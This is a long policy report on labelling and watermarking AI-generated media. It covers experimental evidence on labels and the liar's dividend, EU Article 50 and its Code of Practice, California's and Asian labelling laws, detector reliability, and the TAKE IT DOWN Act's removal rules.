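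In two experiments with 11,044 participants, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels reduced both belief in a post and willingness to share it, even when its claim was true. These results may not conflict, because the earlier experiments could have missed a small effect. But *It Works When It Works* found no effect of AI labels on whether people believed the content of political images or said they would engage with it. All these studies relied on what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do in a real feed.

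Experiments with text also suggest that labels may have narrow effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a label made an article seem less accurate to UK adults but had few wider effects. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans for *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* and found that labelled messages were as persuasive as unlabelled ones.

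*AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative experiment on trust in a news source, which measured a choice as well as an opinion. In it, 2,870 UK adults read the same article from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article carried either a news agency's photograph of protests in California or a close AI imitation, with or without a line stating the picture's source. Participants then chose whether to sign up for the site's newsletter. Between 36.5% and 39.3% of each group signed up, with no reliable differences between groups.

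People were often wrong about whether the picture was AI-generated. Without a source line, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, compared with 45.8% of those who saw the AI image. Crediting the photographer reduced the share for the real photograph only to 42.9%.

People who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even when it was real. However, Adena and colleagues asked about the picture only after people had chosen whether to sign up, and they did not randomly assign who held this belief. Readers who already distrusted the site may have been quicker to suspect its pictures.

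The reason for using AI may matter too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study by Li and Lu in which AI-generated news images reduced trust in the organisation compared with photographs. People responded better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money.

### Do labels make unlabelled content seem authentic?

In 2020, Pennycook and colleagues found that fact-checkers' warnings on some headlines made the others slightly more believable. If AI labels work the same way, a platform that labels only some AI images could make the unlabeled ones more convincing. Researchers call this the implied authenticity effect.

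Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether labelling some AI images makes people more likely to believe unlabelled ones. In April 2025, they showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts each, half with real photographs and half with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event shown had taken place. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had a label. An "AI-generated" label reduced belief in the event by 0.27 standard deviations. Seeing labels also increased belief in events shown in unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations.

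Most of that increase may have been harmless. When the researchers analysed unlabelled real photographs and AI images separately, the effect was statistically clear only for the real photographs. People became a little more confident, correctly, that real events had happened. The same confidence would be a problem if a real photograph had a false caption, as in the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

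A rough calculation suggests that partial labelling does more good than harm for AI images. In the experiment, a label reduced belief in an AI image by 0.091 on a scale from 0 to 1, while belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011. If a platform labels one AI image in three, as platforms did on average in Indicator's first audit, there are two unlabelled images for every labelled one. Their combined increase of 0.022 is about a quarter of the drop from one label. But the experiment labelled half of the AI images, and people might respond differently to rarer labels.

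*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI images. It attributes this to two opposing reactions: people took the missing label as a sign of authenticity, but the labels they had already seen made them more suspicious of everything. An earlier experiment by Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for text headlines.

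The implied authenticity effect therefore seems real in some settings, but small, and it may disappear when labels also make people more suspicious in general. That suspicion can also make people doubt genuine evidence.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron argued in 2019 that dishonest people can benefit from this kind of doubt. Once the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is fake. They can escape the consequences by creating enough uncertainty, without proving the claim. Chesney and Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. If they are right, warning people about deepfakes could also make false denials more plausible.

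In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested how people respond when a politician dismisses a real scandal as misinformation. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read an invented statement from the politician calling the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Other participants saw no response from the politician.

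Two of the experiments, in February 2021 and November 2022, presented the scandals either as text or as video. The table shows how much each statement increased support for the politician compared with silence, in standard deviations:

| Politician's statement | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
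| Blames opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the 2021 text experiment, about 44% of participants opposed the politician when the politician did not respond, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician falsely claimed misinformation. With video, the false claims mostly failed to reduce opposition.

The 2022 experiment repeated the 2021 one exactly, so the single positive result for video needs an explanation. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, which would fit Chesney and Citron's argument. But greater awareness should also have made the statement about uncertainty more effective, and the statement still had no clear effect for video. The experiment also took place just after the 2022 midterm elections, when party loyalties may have made people more receptive to blaming opponents.

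It is also unclear how much of the benefit depends on doubts about technology. In the text experiments, calling a story misinformation worked better than silence or an apology, but Schiff and colleagues conclude only that it was at least as effective as a simple denial. The claims didn't consistently reduce belief in the scandal. Some supporters may have wanted a reason to stay loyal, whether or not they believed it.

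Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) looked again at video in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine clip of one of two US state politicians slurring their words in a speech. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the clip a deepfake or apologised. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the politician's leadership ability at about 4.2 after the deepfake claim and 3.0 after the apology. They were also more likely to think the clip was fake after reading the deepfake claim.

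This is evidence that a false denial can work against video, but it doesn't directly replicate the earlier video experiments, which compared denial with silence. This study compared it with an apology, which admits the misconduct. The researchers attributed only about a sixth of the difference in ratings to the belief that the clip was fake. Much of the rest may have arisen because confessing lowered the politicians' ratings. The participants were also judging foreign politicians they probably didn't know, so they had little other information to use.

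Neither set of experiments found that false claims of misinformation reduced general trust in the media. *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*, a summary of the work by Schiff and colleagues, reports that fact-checking can eliminate the support a politician gains from such claims.

### A real video dismissed as fake

People also dismiss genuine footage that the person in it wants them to believe. Recently, social media users cited Hive's mistaken score for the genuine café video of Benjamin Netanyahu to support a rumour that he was dead. Schiff and colleagues mention an earlier case in Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the healthy-looking president was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup.

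In these cases, people spreading a rumour about someone else benefited, so the liar's dividend isn't limited to politicians hiding their own misconduct. Experiments that measure support for a politician after a scandal don't show how well the tactic works for people spreading rumours about others.

A classifier's score can't settle such a dispute. Independent evidence of the event is more useful, as it was when AFP checked the photograph of the US pilot in Kuwait. But it may arrive only after a false claim has spread, and some real events are recorded only once.

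### "AI-generated", "origin unknown" and "no credentials found"

The label "AI-generated" tells people how someone made an image. "Origin unknown" and "no credentials found" report only that a check didn't produce an answer. Researchers have tested the first wording repeatedly, but none of the label experiments described above tested either of the others. The table compares the effects of different wordings on belief, in standard deviations:

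| Wording | Experiment | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | −0.14 |
| "AI-generated" | Pawelczyk and colleagues | −0.27 |
| "Manipulated" | Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | −0.27 |
| "False" | Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | −0.23 |
| "Misleading", with a note about AI | Pawelczyk and colleagues | −0.28 |
| AI-generated and could mislead people | Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | −0.34 |
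| "Origin unknown" | No direct test | – |
| "No credentials found" | No direct test | – |

The two studies asked different questions, so comparing labels within a study is safer than comparing them across studies. Pawelczyk and colleagues found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading", but both of their labels explained that the post contained AI media. Wittenberg and colleagues found that "AI-Generated" was better than "False" at helping people understand how an image was made. People often treated the "AI-Generated" label as a warning about truth, but it was no substitute for one.

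Adding detail to AI labels may help. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that people considered more detailed labels clearer and more trustworthy, and that the detail did not reduce engagement. Who issues the label seems to matter less. In *No easy fix to countering AI-generated visual disinformation* (2025), Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues compared AI labels, fact-checkers' labels and community notes among 1,018 people in the Netherlands and found no significant difference overall. Community notes worked best on false images about immigration, especially among people with strong anti-migrant views.

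The closest evidence on how people interpret "no credentials found" comes from a study by Feng and colleagues of indicators similar to C2PA's. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that participants in that study confused the credibility of the indicator with that of the media. People might therefore read "no credentials found" as a warning about the picture, although the message would apply to almost every authentic photograph online. Young and colleagues call for more research on how tools display provenance, partly so that people don't discredit authentic media that lack it.

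"Origin unknown" could have the same effect, and a politician might quote it to support a false denial. Or people might see either phrase so often that they stop noticing it. To find out, researchers would need to show people the same real and synthetic images with each wording and with no label, and pair them with both true and false claims. They could also add a politician's denial to some real videos to see whether "origin unknown" makes it more convincing.

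## What do current laws require, and can the technology deliver it?

Several governments now require labels on AI-generated content, along with hidden marks that software can read and public tools for checking them. The EU and California began to apply such rules in August 2026, after China, South Korea and India. Depending on the law, the duty falls on the company behind the generator, the platform or the person who posts the content. This matters because marks often disappear as content passes from one to the next.

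### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark generated images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Deployers, the organisations and people who use those systems, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial no later than when someone first sees or hears it. They must also disclose some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

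Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the EU market. Deployers got no extension, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine for failing to mark output at €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

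Article 50 exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treated improvements in quality as standard editing. It is unclear whether the exemption would cover the AI-sharpened photograph of the US pilot in Kuwait, because sharpening improves quality but the tool also seems to have changed the number of fingers on the man's hands.

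The European Commission approved the guidelines' content on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began, but postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). Jarovsky's article links to the guidelines in the EU's Official Journal, which suggests the Commission has since adopted them.

Many of the people who handle a viral file have no duty under Article 50, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. The draft guidelines would still have covered some individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest, but generally not platforms that only host or transmit other people's content. The largest platforms have separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. A company outside the EU has to comply with Article 50 if people in the EU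 use its system's output.

### What the Code of Practice requires of generators

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but doesn't specify a technique. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to write a voluntary code, which it published on 10 June 2026. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that no single technique meets all four requirements for most content that can spread online.

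For images, video and audio, companies that sign the Code must attach digitally signed metadata recording that AI generated or manipulated the content, and embed an invisible watermark. One of these marks is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and for a system built into a physical product that prevents the output from leaving it. A company may use a different technique, or only one, if it can prove that the result is at least as good.

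The Code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits. The unsigned metadata field that Meta was using in early 2026 would not be enough. The rules on protecting signing keys include an exception for systems that people run on their own computers, where the company can't keep a key secret.

The required metadata supports only one of the five claims about origin, that the item is synthetic. The Code encourages but doesn't require companies to add the names of the system and the company, and the time of generation. An investigator can often still identify the company, because each company's detector must show whether content came from its own system.

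The Code does little to help trace copies. Freshfields notes that the first draft required fingerprinting or logging "where necessary", whereas the final version makes both optional. Detectors must also delete submitted files as soon as the check is finished. This protects a journalist's unpublished material, but it also prevents a company from keeping the files to work out when a copy began to circulate.

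### Free detectors and a deadline for connecting them

Companies that sign the Code must give the public a free way to check for their marks in content the public may see. Signatories with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use when their detector is expensive to run. Fact-checkers, journalists, researchers, regulators and civil society groups always get free access, with no limit on the number of requests.

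The detector must state whether its result comes from metadata, a watermark or another technique. A user can also request a signed copy of the result, which must include a timestamp and a hash of the file. A fact-checker could use the signed copy to prove that the detector gave the published result for that file, which a screenshot can't do.

If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. If it shuts down its own detector without replacing it, it must give the detector to the authorities. These rules could help investigators with images that resurface years later, but not with images made before the company began marking its output.

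Companies also have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and the Code offers several ways to do this. A common interface could send a file to the relevant detectors. An open watermark, called a signpost, could indicate which detector to use. Companies could also build a shared detector that others may join, or find another solution that works comparably well. An earlier draft required a publicly readable watermark in all images, video and audio, but the final version makes it one of these options.

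Google's SynthID service could become the basis of a shared detector. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners. To meet the Code's terms for a shared detector, the service would have to be open to any other company that signs the Code, including small ones.

### Icons for deepfakes

Another part of the Code covers how deployers should disclose deepfakes. It provides three free icons built around the letters "AI": one for fully generated content, one for AI-modified content, and a basic one that deployers can add their own text to. Deployers may use an equivalent label instead. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which reproduces the Commission's guidance, reports that the basic icon did better on every measure in user tests when it had a text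 label such as "modified".

The icon should normally be in the picture itself, so that people still see it after someone downloads or reshares the file. In video, the label must appear at the start, at regular intervals and after any interruption, according to Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Audio needs a short spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound at the beginning.

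These rules should reduce one common problem on social media, where someone copies a file and the post's label doesn't come with it. But it is easy to crop out a visible icon or trim a disclaimer from the first seconds of a recording. Repeated labels in a video are harder to avoid, although a screenshot taken between two of them would show none.

Separate icons for generated and modified content could also help with reversal attacks. In the example of the sports crowd with one altered face, "AI modified" would be less misleading than "AI-generated", although it wouldn't show which part had changed. The Code encourages but doesn't require deployers to add that detail in a second layer that users can open.

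Bontcheva and colleagues write that disclosure is meant to tell people that a deepfake is artificial, not whether to trust it. The labelling experiments suggest that many people won't make this distinction.

### Who has signed, and has enforcement begun?

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code. The European Commission lists 103 for the part on marking and 219 for the part on deepfake labels. Signatories of the marking part include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Synthesia. Meta links its decision to sign to the labelling policy it announced in February 2024 (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*).

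Black Forest Labs is also on the list. In the 2025 study of 50 image systems, many services built on its models added no detectable mark. The Code encourages model developers to build watermarking into their models, which would help such services comply.

The list of signatories for marking doesn't include Midjourney, Adobe, Stability AI, ByteDance or xAI, which makes Grok. These companies must still obey Article 50 where it applies to them, but they have to show by other means that their marks are adequate. The European Commission says different national authorities will assess them individually, whereas signatories can rely on the Code's measures across the EU.

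Signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* does not prove compliance with Article 50. Gleiss Lutz points out that authorities can still find a violation when a company has followed the Code, and that the courts have the final say on what Article 50 means. According to the Code, however, enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow it.

Authorities have been able to enforce the marking rule against new systems since August, but against older ones only since 2 December. Indicator's finding in August that seven of 13 companies had no public detector was not evidence that they were breaking EU law, because their existing products still had four months to comply. Jarovsky's account of the December deadline describes the possible fines but doesn't report that any have been imposed.

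### California's AI Transparency Act

California's legislature passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942. In October 2025, Assembly Bill 853 delayed the original duties and extended the law to platforms and cameras. The amended Act has three stages:

| Start date | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users or visitors | Provide a free detector, offer users a visible label and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio |
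| 1 January 2027 | Social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users | Look for standard provenance data, let users inspect it and not knowingly strip it |
| 1 January 2027 | Websites that host generators for others to download | Not knowingly offer generators that omit the required disclosures |
| 1 January 2028 | Makers of new cameras, phones and recorders | Offer a hidden disclosure and switch it on by default |

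The hidden disclosure must convey more than the metadata the EU Code requires. It must give the company, the system, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either in the file or through a link to a permanent web page. An intact disclosure would show that an item was synthetic and which tool made it, but would not name the user.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate one. The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can sue, but private individuals can't.

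The later stages may still be challenged, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

### China, South Korea and India

China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. AI generators must add visible labels to content that could mislead people and write a record into the file's metadata. Platforms must check the metadata of uploaded files. If it contains a record of AI generation, they label the post as AI-generated. If it doesn't, but the uploader declares the content AI-generated, they label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a record nor a declaration, but the platform detects other signs of AI, it labels the post as suspected AI-generated content.

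South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer generative AI to tell people when output is artificial, and to do so clearly when the output is hard to distinguish from reality. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. A service that lets users create synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata or another provenance record. The largest social platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, use technical tools to check their answers, and label synthetic content.

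| Law | Generator | Platform | Uploader |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Marks output and makes it detectable | No duty if it only hosts content | Discloses deepfakes, but personal use is mostly exempt |
| California | Adds a hidden disclosure and provides a detector | Displays provenance data from 2027 | No duty |
| China | Adds visible labels and metadata | Checks files and labels posts | Declares AI content |
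| South Korea | Tells people that output is artificial | No general duty | No duty for ordinary users |
| India | Labels output and embeds a provenance record | Asks uploaders and checks their answers, if it is large | Declares AI content on large platforms |

The laws in China and India can cover content that the generator never marked, because they also put duties on uploaders and platforms. But someone who wants to deceive people is unlikely to declare a fake, so the platform has to rely on a detection classifier, which may miss the fake or flag a real photograph. With China's "suspected" label, viewers can at least see that the evidence is weaker. Under India's rules, platforms have to use the same uncertain classifier score to decide whether to label the content.

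Bontcheva and colleagues judged that classifiers were not yet mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, so the EU Code lets signatories offer them in addition to marks but not as a substitute.

### "Extraordinarily difficult to remove"

California requires the hidden disclosure to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Signed metadata can't meet that standard alone, because a screenshot removes it. The disclosure therefore has to be in a watermark or linked from one.

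The best watermarks come close to this standard in ordinary use, as SynthID did in Google's benchmark. But Meta's detector missed more than half of the company's own pictures after Reuters cropped them, and cropping takes a few seconds on a phone. Few people would call a required disclosure extraordinarily difficult to remove if it relied on that mark.

The information in a watermark, called its payload, can also become unreadable while the watermark itself is still detectable, as happened with SynthID in Google's harshest tests. A detector might still identify a heavily edited image as coming from a participating company but be unable to read the unique identifier that California requires.

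California requires a mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Watermarks can't fully meet that standard against experts, because under certain assumptions no watermark can withstand a determined attacker. Without the qualifier about technical feasibility, the legislature could not have required a mark that no one can remove.

### What "technically feasible" excuses

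Article 50 has a similar qualifier. Providers' marks must be robust "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Code repeats this condition but also lists what marks should survive, including compression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, printing and scanning, and filming a screen.

The list makes it harder for a company to dismiss ordinary sharing as an unusual attack. If a rival's watermark survives cropping at a reasonable cost, a company whose own mark does not will struggle to argue that survival is infeasible. Comparing companies helps less with filmed screens, because every company's watermark may fail that test for now. Google's tool missed a SynthID mark in the one photograph of a screen that EBU Spotlight described.

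The Code sets no numerical thresholds for the items on this list, such as a minimum share of marks that must survive or a maximum rate of false positives. Until common benchmarks exist, companies may test themselves against their own. Garina identifies this as a weakness and adds that much will depend on how national authorities interpret the Code.

A company's choice of test can easily change the result. For example, Meta could report that its detector found all 40 of the original pictures in the Reuters test, or that it found 18 of the 40 crops. Trimming only the edges would probably have given a figure in between, and the company could call any of these tests realistic. A useful standard would have to specify how much of the picture remains after cropping, how many times it is compressed, and the detector's false positive rate.

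The standard for deliberate attacks is looser still. Companies must decide which threats are plausible and assess how well their marks resist copying, removal and other tampering, but they don't have to show that an attack fails. This is realistic given the evidence on removal, but compliance with the Code doesn't guarantee a secure watermark.

### Do two layers solve the problem?

The Code judges a company's marks by how well they work together, and it never claims that metadata or watermarks are sufficient separately. This is a reasonable reply to critics who list the weaknesses of each technique. A watermark can survive when a platform strips the metadata. If the file stays intact, the signed metadata can provide details that a watermark has no room for.

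Marking media with both a manifest and a watermark works for ordinary sharing only as long as the watermark survives. Once a platform has removed the manifest, the watermark is the only machine-readable evidence left, and cropping the media or photographing it on a screen can remove that too.

The EU Code leaves this gap open because it only encourages platforms to preserve metadata. Signatories must keep existing metadata when someone feeds a marked file into their AI tools, and must ban users from deliberately removing it. But the ban doesn't stop platforms' automatic processing, which removes most metadata.

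Downloadable models are another gap. The developer of an open-source model only has to tell users in its documentation not to remove marks. Someone who deletes the line of code that adds a watermark may not be breaking any rule in the Code. California's duty on hosting websites is stronger because, from 2027, it could make unmarked generators harder to find, but it won't affect copies already downloaded.

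### Public detectors bring their own risks

Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which has signed the Code, had warned in January 2026 that companies need extra safeguards before opening watermark detectors to the public. They suggested using several watermarks or separate keys, so that someone who learns to defeat the public detector doesn't defeat every mark. The Code requires public access but only encourages protections such as limits on how often people can query a detector. It also forbids limits for researchers and fact-checkers, so companies will need to verify anyone who claims to be one.

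California allows companies to restrict access to their detection tools when there is a demonstrable security risk, which gives them more room to respond to an attack. Both laws let ordinary people check a picture, even though this gives attackers some help. That tradeoff seems sensible for images whose identifying marks nobody has tried to remove, since fact-checkers already depend on these tools.

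Connecting many detectors creates a less obvious problem. Suppose software sends a picture to every detector and reports a mark if any of them finds one. If the detectors make independent errors, the chance that an unmarked picture gets at least one false positive is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is each detector's false positive rate and *n* is the number of detectors:

| Detectors checked | Each wrong once in 1,000 | Each wrong once in 10,000 | Each wrong once in a million |
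|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |

Google's benchmark used a false positive rate of one in 1,000. With 50 detectors at that setting, nearly one unmarked picture in 20 would appear to carry somebody's watermark. Companies could avoid this by making each detector stricter, but the detectors would then miss more damaged watermarks.

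A signpost watermark would reduce the number of detectors that software needs to run. But because anyone can read it, an attacker can study it more easily than a secret mark. If someone removes the signpost, the software may have to try every detector, and a false signpost could send it to the wrong one. The Code requires safeguards against misuse but leaves their design to the companies.

### Should platforms show every standard label?

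The EU Code does not address the loss of provenance data, but California will from January 2027. Large platforms will have to look for this data in uploads and must not knowingly strip it, as far as this is technically feasible. None of the platforms in The Washington Post's test kept the credentials, so compliance would be a large change.

To provide useful credentials, a platform would have to sign its own compressed copy of each upload. The C2PA standard already supports this, so platforms can't easily claim it is technically impossible, although doing it for billions of uploads would cost money.

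Young and colleagues raise a different objection, about the quality of the data. Some standard formats carry no signature, so a rule requiring platforms to display all standard metadata could spread manipulated claims. Someone could write "AI-generated" into the metadata of a genuine photograph, and the platform would display that claim to every viewer.

California's law covers provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards body, which includes some unsigned formats as well as C2PA. But platforms must notify users only about data that reliably indicates whether AI made the content or a device captured it. A platform could reasonably argue that an unsigned field isn't reliable. Until a court or regulator agrees, it might display unsigned data anyway to avoid a penalty.

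Young and colleagues recommend that platforms distinguish between secure and insecure provenance data. For viral content, this seems better than showing only high-confidence results, which would hide even accurate unsigned labels such as Meta's. A notice that the file contains an unsigned claim of AI generation would keep that information visible without making it look verified, but researchers would have to test whether viewers understand the difference.

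The study also advises lawmakers to raise their demands gradually, as methods become ready for wide use. The EU partly follows this approach by delaying its deadline for connecting watermark detectors. California's timetable for cameras also allows time for development, but the technology may not be ready by then. The state's law doesn't require the secure enclave that Young and colleagues recommend, so a manufacturer could offer the disclosure in 2028 with a flaw like Nikon's. People would also keep using older cameras that don't sign anything.

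## How should policy treat content that cannot be attributed?

Platforms, courts and election authorities would still have to deal with files that carry no reliable evidence of origin even if every company obeyed these laws. While a platform waits for proof, the item stays in people's feeds, and an election authority may have only a few hours to act before the polls close.

Any rule for unattributable content will apply mostly to ordinary authentic media, since so few files keep a manifest. A rule strict enough to stop most fakes could also suppress a lot of genuine evidence. Policymakers have five main options: act on harm regardless of origin, tell viewers that the origin is unknown, slow distribution during an emergency, treat missing credentials as suspicious, or certify authentic material when someone captures it.

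### Acting on the harm

A victim often needs help long before anyone can trace a file, and may suffer the same harm whoever made it. Microsoft's *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* makes this point about intimate images, whether real or AI-generated. The number of such images is another reason not to wait for attribution. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026) cites an estimate that Grok generated 3 million sexualised images of adults and children within days in late 2025, far more than investigators could trace one by one.

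Removing content because it is harmful works as a policy only when people can recognise the harm without knowing whether the item is genuine. Sharing an intimate image without consent is harmful whether the image is real or fake. A video of a minister taking a bribe wrongs the minister if it is fake but informs the public if it is real, so a rule that removed it as harmful would help corrupt officials suppress evidence.

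The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, applies the harm-based approach to intimate images. It makes it a crime to publish them without consent, whether they are real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request needs a signature from the person shown or their representative, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that they believe in good faith it is nonconsensual, and contact details. The person doesn't have to show who made the image, who posted it first or whether AI was involved.

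Punishing an offender still requires attribution. *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that included threats of violence and both real and AI-generated sexual images. Prosecutors had to connect those crimes to Strahler. A platform can remove an image without identifying anyone, as long as it keeps the upload records that police may need later.

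### The 48-hour rule in practice

An experiment from before the rule took effect suggests that legal pressure can make a platform act much faster. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) describes how researchers posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported them while posing as the fictional people shown. They reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 through X's own process for non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others during the three-week study.

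X removed the images without needing to trace them first. But it also accepted 25 claims from people who did not exist, so its fast route was open to false claims.

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the platforms' new duties. The FTC (2026) opened a website where victims can report platforms that ignore valid requests or offer no way to make one. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088. The FTC has also sent warning letters to 12 companies with "nudify" tools, which turn pictures of clothed people into sexualised images, because the companies appeared to have no removal process. In September, the FTC was still inviting complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), but it doesn't appear to have announced a penalty against any platform.

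Many platforms now have a reporting process that covers these images. Indicator found an option on X and a form on YouTube that name the Act, but reporting routes vary widely and can be hard to find. Harlan and colleagues examined seven platforms and found that most do not hide a reported image as a precaution. Some reporting options hide it only from the person who reported it.

The Act doesn't require platforms to publish how often they meet the 48-hour deadline, so the rate is unknown. There is also no public count of wrongful removals. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* argues that the Act invites such removals, because it requires no appeal process and sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith. The Act also protects platforms that remove lawful content in good faith. A platform risks a fine for wrongly leaving an image up but no penalty under the Act for wrongly removing one, so a company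 that cared only about penalties would grant every request, however doubtful.

Older figures suggest that granting every request to remove intimate images could lead to many mistakes. Microsoft's *Digital Safety Content Report* records 1,086 such requests in 2025, of which the company acted on 723, or 67%. It gives no reasons for the rest. But Windows Central's *Here's how Microsoft's crackdown on 'revenge porn' is going so far* reports a similar rate, 63% of 537 requests, for the scheme's first six months in 2015. Microsoft refused the others largely because they were not about intimate images shared without consent. If other platforms receive a similar mix, granting every request could be wrong up to a third of the time.

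Appeals and penalties would help but wouldn't stop all abuse. US copyright law lets an uploader contest a removal and makes people liable for knowingly false claims. Even so, the *Transparency Report Update* (2026) from Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, describes continued abuse of the copyright system.

Fast removal with a fast appeal is still the better choice for intimate images, because a platform can restore a lawful picture a few days later but can't recall the copies people saved while it was deciding. Techdirt suggests that platforms publish how many requests they receive, reject and later reverse, which would show whether the number of mistakes is acceptable.

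The Act is also weaker against altered copies. Platforms must make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies", but Orrick notes that it is unclear how far this duty extends. If "identical" means the same bytes, the duty doesn't cover a screenshot or re-encoded version. Platforms can find many of these copies with fingerprints, and Microsoft already uses fingerprints supplied by victims through StopNCII to find matches in Bing's image results. A match is enough because the platform doesn't need to know which copy came first. But fingerprints can't be used to find a newly generated image of the same person, so the victim has to find and report that separately.

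### Telling viewers that the origin is unknown

An "origin unknown" notice is accurate, leaves the item available, and doesn't require a platform to guess. But it would apply to almost everything online, could support false denials, and hasn't been tested.

A notice would be more useful if it appeared only on items that people were sharing as evidence for a disputed claim. It could also report what investigators had found. For the video of the ship and the wave, a platform might write: "Online since at least 14 March 2026. Original source unknown." The date would help viewers reject a claim that the clip was recent, which "origin unknown" alone would not.

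### Slowing distribution in an emergency

During a riot, a disaster or an election, a platform can stop recommending an item and disable one-tap sharing while officials check the claim. People can still view the item and send someone a link. Slowing the item's spread is easier to reverse than removing the item, and gives fact-checkers time to find an earlier copy or a witness.

Suppose a clip has 1,000 views and the number doubles every 30 minutes. After four hours it has 256,000. If the limits slow the doubling to once an hour, it has 16,000. A short delay can prevent many views at the start, but far fewer once most people have seen the clip.

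In April 2020, WhatsApp stopped users from forwarding an already much-forwarded message to more than one chat at a time, and it later reported a 70% fall in such messages. This is some evidence that making forwarding harder reduces sharing. The figure came from the company and counted true messages as well as false ones, so it doesn't show that people were better informed.

Such limits also slow the spread of genuine warnings, and a government could exploit them by declaring an emergency whenever embarrassing footage appeared. Platforms should therefore set a short deadline in advance, publish their reasons for the restriction, and lift it if nobody has found evidence against the claim by then. They should also exempt warnings from known emergency services, such as evacuation notices.

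### Treating missing credentials as suspicious

If audiences distrusted files without credentials, camera makers and platforms would have a strong reason to add and preserve credentials. People who make fakes would also have to forge a credential instead of deleting one. But this policy of distrust works only if nearly all genuine files keep their credentials.

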